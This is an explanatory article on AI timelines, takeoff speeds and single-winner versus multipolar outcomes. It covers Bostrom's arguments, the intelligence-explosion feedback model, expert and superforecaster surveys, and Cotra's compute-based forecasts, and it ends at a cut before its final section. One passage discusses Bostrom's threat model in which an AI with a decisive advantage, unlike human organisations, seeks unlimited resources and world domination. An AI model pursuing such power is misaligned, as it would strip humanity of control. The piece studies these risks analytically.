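# AI timelines, takeoff speeds and multipolar scenarios since 2015: what has and has not been settled

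## What did Superintelligence claim, and what do the terms mean?

Since the mid-2010s, a small research field has worked on three connected questions about artificial intelligence: when machines will match human ability across most kinds of work, how fast they will then move past it, and whether one project or many will hold the resulting power. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. A multipolar scenario is an outcome in which several AI systems, developers or states hold power and none dominates.

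Much of this vocabulary became standard through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used the title word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Most of the book is about how people could keep control of a superintelligence. The claims about dates, speed and winners come first because they set the conditions under which people would have to solve that problem.

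Bostrom wrote that superintelligence seemed "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, said no one could predict the date precisely, and warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

### Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky

The central idea is fifty years older than the book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason to expect this loop but doesn't establish how fast it would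 run. The loop might run slowly or stop if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that rate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again on stage in June 2011, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky defended a very rapid takeoff, nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected a gradual one, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

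### The dates

Bostrom's discussion of timelines relied mainly on surveys he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the full account of that work, describes a short questionnaire that they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The large surveys of later years define HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their dates are not directly comparable with these.

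The median answers were as follows.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
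| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

One group strongly influenced the combined 50% date of 2040. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were committed to building it, supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the medians in the other groups were eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom also left out of their averages the 28 answers of "never" for the 90% mark.

Poll results could vary greatly with who was asked and how the question was worded. Müller and Bostrom also report an unpublished poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. It had 123 answers to a question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never".

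Bostrom told readers to take the survey numbers "with some grains of salt" because the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. His own view was later than the survey's, and he thought a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. He concluded only that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. Very few arrival dates would count against a claim this weak.

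### The speed of takeoff

Bostrom separated the date of takeoff from its duration. In his account, takeoff starts when a machine matches an individual human adult who has the tools and information of 2014. It ends when a machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Someone could therefore believe that takeoff is a century away and still expect it to last only a few days.

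He sorted the possibilities by how much time they would leave for a response:

- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People could do little beyond what they had prepared in advance, and might not notice anything unusual before the outcome was fixed.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Governments could apply the institutions they already had, but would lack the time to build new ones.
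- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to negotiate treaties, train experts and try several approaches in sequence.

To reason about which was likeliest he wrote down a simple ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If a team supplies 10 units of effort a month and recalcitrance is 10, the system gains one point a month. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise the gain to two points. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative" because nobody had specified how to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. It is useful for showing that a fast takeoff needs either high optimization power or low recalcitrance, and for directing attention to how each might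 change near the human level.

The effort term is unusual because the system itself can eventually contribute to it. Bostrom called the point beyond which the system does more to improve itself than everyone else does together "the crossover", and he worked through a case. Suppose that outside effort stays constant at *c* and that the system's intelligence, *I*, doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law combined with better software. Steady effort is then producing steady percentage growth, which can only happen if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/*I*. In symbols:

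*dI/dt = cI*

At the crossover the system's own contribution has grown as large as the outside one. Total effort has doubled, and it goes on growing with the system:

*dI/dt = (c + I) I*

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. By the same equation, the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom pointed out that physical limits would slow the growth before then.

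The dramatic result in this example comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. We can't tell from the historical pace of progress which case applies unless we also know how much effort went into it. If the number of engineers was growing over the same years, each new gain took more work than the example supposes, and recalcitrance was falling more slowly or not at all. Bostrom offered the case only as an illustration, and drew from it the more modest claim that feedback after the crossover strongly tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been.

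Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A single missing insight might be holding up the whole field, in which case the first system to have it would leap from below human ability to well above it. Once the software worked, its owners could buy more computers to run many more copies or run them faster. Bostrom called it a "hardware overhang" when enough computers for this already exist. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old child, but at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. Following Yudkowsky, Bostrom also suggested that people may misjudge the gap between a dull person and Einstein, which looks wide to humans but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine might therefore cross it quickly, even after taking a long time to reach it.

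These are mostly arguments that recalcitrance *could* be low, and Bostrom conceded that the shape of the curve was "not yet well characterized". His argument about effort is stronger because it requires only that people put more money and talent into a project that shows spectacular promise. He also granted that no transition of this size and speed had ever happened, so fast and moderate takeoffs have a historical base rate of zero. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" than a slow one, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded". A slow takeoff could happen if, for example, the first human-level system already needed an expensive supercomputer that nobody could cheaply scale up.

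The experts in Bostrom's own survey were more doubtful about speed than he was. Müller and Bostrom asked them how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty; among the most-cited authors, they were 5% and 50%. Two years already falls inside Bostrom's moderate range, so the typical respondent gave at most a 10% chance of a takeoff that was fast or at the quicker end of moderate. Bostrom said he thought superintelligence soon after HLMI was more likely than the respondents did.

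Writers since 2014 have used "slow" and "fast" in other senses, which makes old and new statements easy to misread. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, applies "slow" to a takeoff of months or years, the range that Bostrom called moderate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a definition he later debated with Yudkowsky. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be very fast by historical standards. CeSIA also notes that people often treat "fast" and "discontinuous" as the same thing, although a very fast takeoff could still follow a smooth, predictable curve.

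### One winner or many

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A singleton is a world order, good or bad, with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcement, as long as the agency could solve all the major problems of global coordination.

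Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how much the projects' takeoffs overlap. In a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly finish before any rival had begun, because rivals in past technology races typically trailed by months or years. In a slow takeoff, several projects were "highly likely" to take off at the same time. A moderate takeoff could go either way. Even projects whose takeoffs overlapped might not finish together, since the leader would pull away after its crossover.

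These claims leave open whether one project will win. Bostrom called a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but by his account a moderate takeoff could produce one winner or several. The chance of a single winner therefore depends heavily on how the probability divides between takeoffs lasting days and those lasting years, and he gave no figure for that. He also devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, covering human wages in a world of cheap digital workers and the chance that a singleton might form later.

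A project with a decisive advantage would still have to choose to use it. Bostrom compared this to the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and might have imposed a world order by force. Instead, it proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch plan of 1946, which Stalin rejected. Human organisations have reasons to hold back: they value each further gain less, they fear irreversible mistakes, their members worry about being purged by a smaller faction, and conquest takes lives and money. Bostrom argued that an AI might not share these restraints, because it might seek unlimited resources, predict the consequences more accurately and have no internal factions. This part of the argument depends on the AI's goals, and it applies only loosely to a company or state that controls a powerful AI.

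The three questions are connected because the answer to one changes what the others imply. A six-month lead matters a lot if takeoff lasts a week and very little if it lasts thirty years. Timelines matter because they determine who is ahead when takeoff starts. Bostrom expected governments to monitor and nationalise promising projects once prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence was close. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for such projects, and he thought they were especially likely to miss a breakthrough that came before the issue was publicly prominent. An early arrival would therefore favour whoever was already working on the problem, possibly a small team, while a later one would give states time to take over the projects.

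The date can also affect the speed. If one missing idea delays the software for decades while computers keep getting cheaper, the first working system could be copied at once onto the hardware accumulated by then, and takeoff is likely to be faster than it would have been earlier.

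## What dates do expert surveys and forecasters give?

Bostrom relied on 170 questionnaires. Later surveys have been much larger, and the longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts and its collaborators have now put almost the same questions to researchers at leading AI conferences four times, so readers can see how opinion has changed. The latest results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

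The main question uses the strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task, not just most professions. Respondents estimate when such machines will be possible, which could be well before employers use them.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

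The 50% date, usually called a median, is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's points before averaging the curves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the third survey combined 1,714 answers. Under this method, people with very late dates have a lot of influence. If three in ten respondents thought HLMI was centuries away, the other seven would have to average about 71% before the combined figure reached 50%.

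*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers by a different team, which gave a 50% date of 2060. That survey changed the definition of HLMI, so its date isn't strictly comparable with the others in the series. AI Impacts went back to the original wording for its second survey, in the summer of 2022, and again approached authors from the same two conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It received 738 replies. After six years of rapid progress in machine learning, the 50% date had moved by about a year, to 2060.

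The large change came in the October 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. The team invited authors from six venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the survey little more than a year before.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the details. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date was now 2042.

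Respondents in 2016 thought HLMI was 45 years away. In the next three surveys the figure fell to 38, 24 and then 18 years, the last in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from respondents predicting an earlier date. The decline does not fit the pattern Müller and Bostrom described, in which predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made.

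### Who answers

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only compare researchers on characteristics visible from outside, not on their opinions.

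Portfolio reports that the survey team thought its sample probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds names. Including more of these researchers would probably make the dates earlier. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with US adults. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

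The staff's view is hard to weigh. Staff use the strongest systems every day and may know about unreleased ones. They also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it. *The AI expectations gap* is itself an Anthropic publication. Academic researchers have a milder form of the same problem, since people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it.

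Respondents gave the 2042 date in December 2024, before AI companies released any of their 2025 or 2026 models. Nobody has yet published a survey of comparable size conducted since then.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put full automation many decades later than HLMI, even though the two milestones look almost the same. If anything, full automation should come first or at the same time, because a machine that can do every task can also do every task that makes up a job.

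| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This result has appeared four times, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticised the answers as inconsistent, and the researchers who ran the survey have said that they don't fully understand the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents in the full-automation group first consider particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. People may also take the occupation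 question to be about adoption and add time for regulation or public resistance, even though the question is only about whether the machines could be built.

A second framing effect arises because AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which HLMI will reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it will exist by a given year. People asked for probabilities tend to imply later dates, even though both questions describe the same curve and should give matching answers. For example, one respondent might name 2045 as the year of a 50% chance, while a similar colleague, asked how likely HLMI is by 2045, might say 30%. AI Impacts pools the two sets of answers, so the published date depends partly on how many people saw each version.

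The 2042 date depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the HLMI wording gives 2042 and the other wording gives 2098. That 56-year gap is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date since 2016. The HLMI answer gets most of the press coverage, but there is no obvious reason to prefer it, so anyone who reports that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" could use the same survey to report the later date.

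Changes over time are better evidence than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stays the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the full-automation date 66 years earlier. It is fairly safe to conclude that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. Some caution is needed because the survey expanded from two venues to six, which changed the population, and because the full-automation date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

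Individual forecasts from 2023, which AI Impacts plotted next to the combined curve, also vary widely on both sides of it. For some purposes the early part of the curve matters more than the middle. A government that would need ten years to prepare for HLMI, for example, should care more about the 10% chance researchers in 2023 gave it of arriving by 2027 than about their forecast for 2047.

### Superforecasters and Metaculus

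AI researchers know the technology, but most have no particular skill in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore asks both experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting competitions on subjects such as geopolitics. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

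*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of FRI's standing panel. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

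People can easily drop the condition when they repeat these dates. An expert who holds both median views gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if that happens, an even chance that it comes by 2050. Her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% only some years later, when her conditional probability reaches 62.5%. So the FRI date is further from the AI Impacts date of 2042 than it first appears.

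The definitions offer no simple explanation for the difference. FRI sets a higher bar, since AI has to beat a top professional, but it leaves out physical work, while HLMI includes every task from plumbing to surgery. FRI's respondents also answered 16 months later, after fast progress, and still gave later dates. This suggests that the choice of respondents and the form of the question had a large effect.

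Even within the panel, a median can hide opposite views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 question on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a public record, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026 it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a type of Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school-leaving mathematics, and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires a system to pass as human during two hours of hostile questioning,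 assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on exam and programming tests. Both milestones are much less demanding than HLMI or FRI's definition, since a machine could meet them and still be unable to do most jobs.

The Metaculus dates moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, although AI systems improved quickly over the same months. Some forecasters may have decided that earlier expectations were too high. The question rules may also matter, because they require a system to pass specific tests. If nobody runs a formal Turing test or gives a robot a model car to build, the date moves later even if the ability exists.

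Other recent answers fall at both ends of the range. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title puts an intelligence explosion in 2027. In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written about AI, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much. Still, some researchers now think AGI has arrived, while FRI's median expert puts it around mid-century, and a good part of that disagreement must be about what the term means.

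### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2042 or 2050. What can be checked is how the same groups did on nearer events.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also forecast smaller milestones, expecting AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. Chatbots could produce a decent school essay by early 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but this counts very little against their forecast because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

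The 2022 tournament provides a cleaner test because participants gave probabilities for exact results. FRI reviewed four of its AI questions in 2025. Three were about the scores the best systems would reach on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

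| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped more here than general forecasting skill. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

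The evidence supports correcting for this by moving everyone's AGI dates somewhat earlier, but it is hard to say how much. The same improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts cannot have a track record on AGI itself, because it happens at most once.

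The main argument against a large correction is that success on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. A benchmark question is short, contains the information the system needs, and has an answer that someone can check. Much of a job is deciding what the question is, remembering what happened last month, and noticing when something has gone wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* similarly argues that AI is in a sense already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions about quantum physics, but that it remains confused, makes things up and acts poorly on its own. The post predicts that these weaknesses will shrink, and gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

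He then adds a separate delay for adoption, covering regulation, training and the time firms take to change. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. This delay matters for forecasts of wages or economic growth, but it does not justify a later HLMI date, since HLMI concerns only what machines can do. The first problem does affect the HLMI date. If benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of a job, a forecaster could be badly wrong about MMLU and still roughly right about when machines will be able to do everything.

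Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff said AI let them finish a task well suited to AI in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI in their jobs. Part of the difference may be because much of the work at an AI company is programming, where the computer can often test the result. Both figures are based on people's own estimates of the time they saved, not on timed work.

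According to Portfolio, experts on FRI's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The 2030 figures will show whether people who underestimated exam scores also underestimated the use of AI at work, or overestimated it.

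## Can computing power predict when human-level AI arrives?

Surveys collect people's judgements about dates. Another approach starts from a measurable quantity, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If human-level AI needs a certain amount of compute, and the amount developers can afford grows at a known rate, the arrival date can be calculated. Researchers write these large numbers as powers of ten, so 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

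The best-known forecast based on computing power is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. She then estimated the year in which a developer could afford that much compute. TAI could arrive earlier if someone finds a cheaper method, or later if developers have the money but lack the data or skill.

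### Estimating the requirement from biology

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain, the only system known to produce general intelligence, as a guide. To estimate how much computing the brain does, she drew on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. One of his methods counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the brain does the equivalent of 1e13 to 2e17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough. Cotra used 1e15 as her central figure for the brain and 1e16 for a transformative model, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than biology.

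That is the computing power needed to run a mind. The amount needed to train one depends on what counts as the brain's training. Cotra considered several answers, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of the computation one brain does while growing up. At 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

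The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 1e4 FLOP per second, and that about 1e21 of them were alive at any time. Over the whole period, which is 1e16 seconds, that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

The three neural network anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with existing methods. Cotra assumed a model with about 3e14 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then estimated the number of training examples from the observed relationship between a network's size and the amount of data it needs. The compute needed for each example depends on the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to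 the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a company.

The median number of examples in Cotra's report is about 22 trillion, according to a comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, the training cost is:

*1e16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2e13 examples ≈ 7e30 FLOP*

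This is close to Cotra's median of 1e31 for short horizons. Longer horizons raise the compute required in proportion. Cotra's range for the horizon length runs from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

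| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 1e28 instead of 1e27 because Cotra cut off the low end of every distribution. She reasoned that if a training run of 1e23 FLOP, the size of the largest in 2019, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have noticed. She said the weights were her own judgements. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but could see how someone else might put it near a third.

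### From compute to dates

All these figures are based on the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly up to 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combined, these trends would increase "effective compute", which is raw compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

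The probability for any year is then the share of the distribution of computing requirements that developers could afford to meet by that year. The model gave 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

Cotra's model gives very different results with other people's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs the model with forecasts of compute prices and spending that superforecasters made in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The result is a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's inputs gave 47% by 2050. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a much lower median probability for 2070, 3.75%.

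In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 or earlier from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly all remote work. One that could automate most AI research now seemed enough, because it could quickly help build the rest. She also thought programming and machine-learning research were easier to learn over short horizons than she had before, and she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

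Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, built a check in 2021 that uses no facts about the brain. His "semi-informative priors" method treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial, with the chance of success shrinking as failures accumulate. If the first year had a 1-in-300 chance, then after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 is about 4%. Counting trials by research effort or compute raises the figure, because both have grown so quickly, and Davidson's central estimate was about 8%. Cotra's 15% for the same year was higher but not wildly different, even though his method ignored her anchors. The check is weak, however, because it takes almost no account of what AI can already do, and counts even the year GPT-4 came out as another failure.

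### Why the growth rate matters so much

Cotra's anchors for the compute required differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the faster compute grows, the narrower the range of dates they imply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

Suppose the largest training run in early 2023 used 2e25 FLOP, more spending and better hardware increase raw compute 5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as useful each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If human-level AI needs 1e30 FLOP with the algorithms of early 2023, effective compute must grow 50,000-fold, which takes about four years (15^4 = 50,625). If it needs 1e35 FLOP, 100,000 times as much, it takes only about four years more.

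| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to reach 1e30 | Years to reach 1e35 | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 4.0 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 times (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 11.8 | 24.4 | 12.6 |
| 1.3 times (Cotra's algorithms alone) | 41 | 85 | 44 |

If computing power grows 15-fold a year, someone could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 about how much human-level AI requires and still be within five years of the right date. With slower growth, the same error moves the date by decades.

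The assumption to check is therefore fast growth, which probably can't last. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates that raw compute can keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train a new generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. In the example, effective compute reaches about 3e33 by early 2030, which is well past the low requirement but only a thirtieth of the high one. If raw compute then stopped growing and algorithms improved by only 30% a year, reaching the high requirement would take another 13 years. If such a slowdown happens, transformative AI either comes within a few years or may take much longer.

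### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that the comparisons with biology are almost useless for predicting the date. It opens with an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for around 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, AI designers might succeed with far less computing than evolution or a human lifetime used, or fail with far more, depending on how well they understand intelligence. He argued that we can't work out which case applies to us from how much computing the brain uses. He also expected AI methods to change in a way that forecasts assuming smooth improvement in algorithms would not capture.

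One reply is that the report was trying to set an upper bound on the date. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so if it would work by some year, AI should arrive by about that year. A more efficient method would only bring the date forward. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too low for distant years, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then, and too high for the near future, when regulation or other bottlenecks might cause delays.

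This reply makes the method more reasonable but doesn't justify the 2050 median. Anyone who expects a route needing less computing power to be found before the brute-force one becomes affordable should give an earlier median than the brute-force calculation does. Yet Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's figures had roughly matched her overall view in 2020, so for her they were more than a bound. The dispute has continued partly because people acted on the number. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed badly founded timelines, with Cotra's 30-year median as the main example, had controlled funding.

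Events have so far supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that no change of paradigm has upset the framework, and that most of the improvement since 2020 came from the larger training runs Cotra expected. But it credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. Quick success with deep learning now looks the more likely of the two.

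### The error about algorithms

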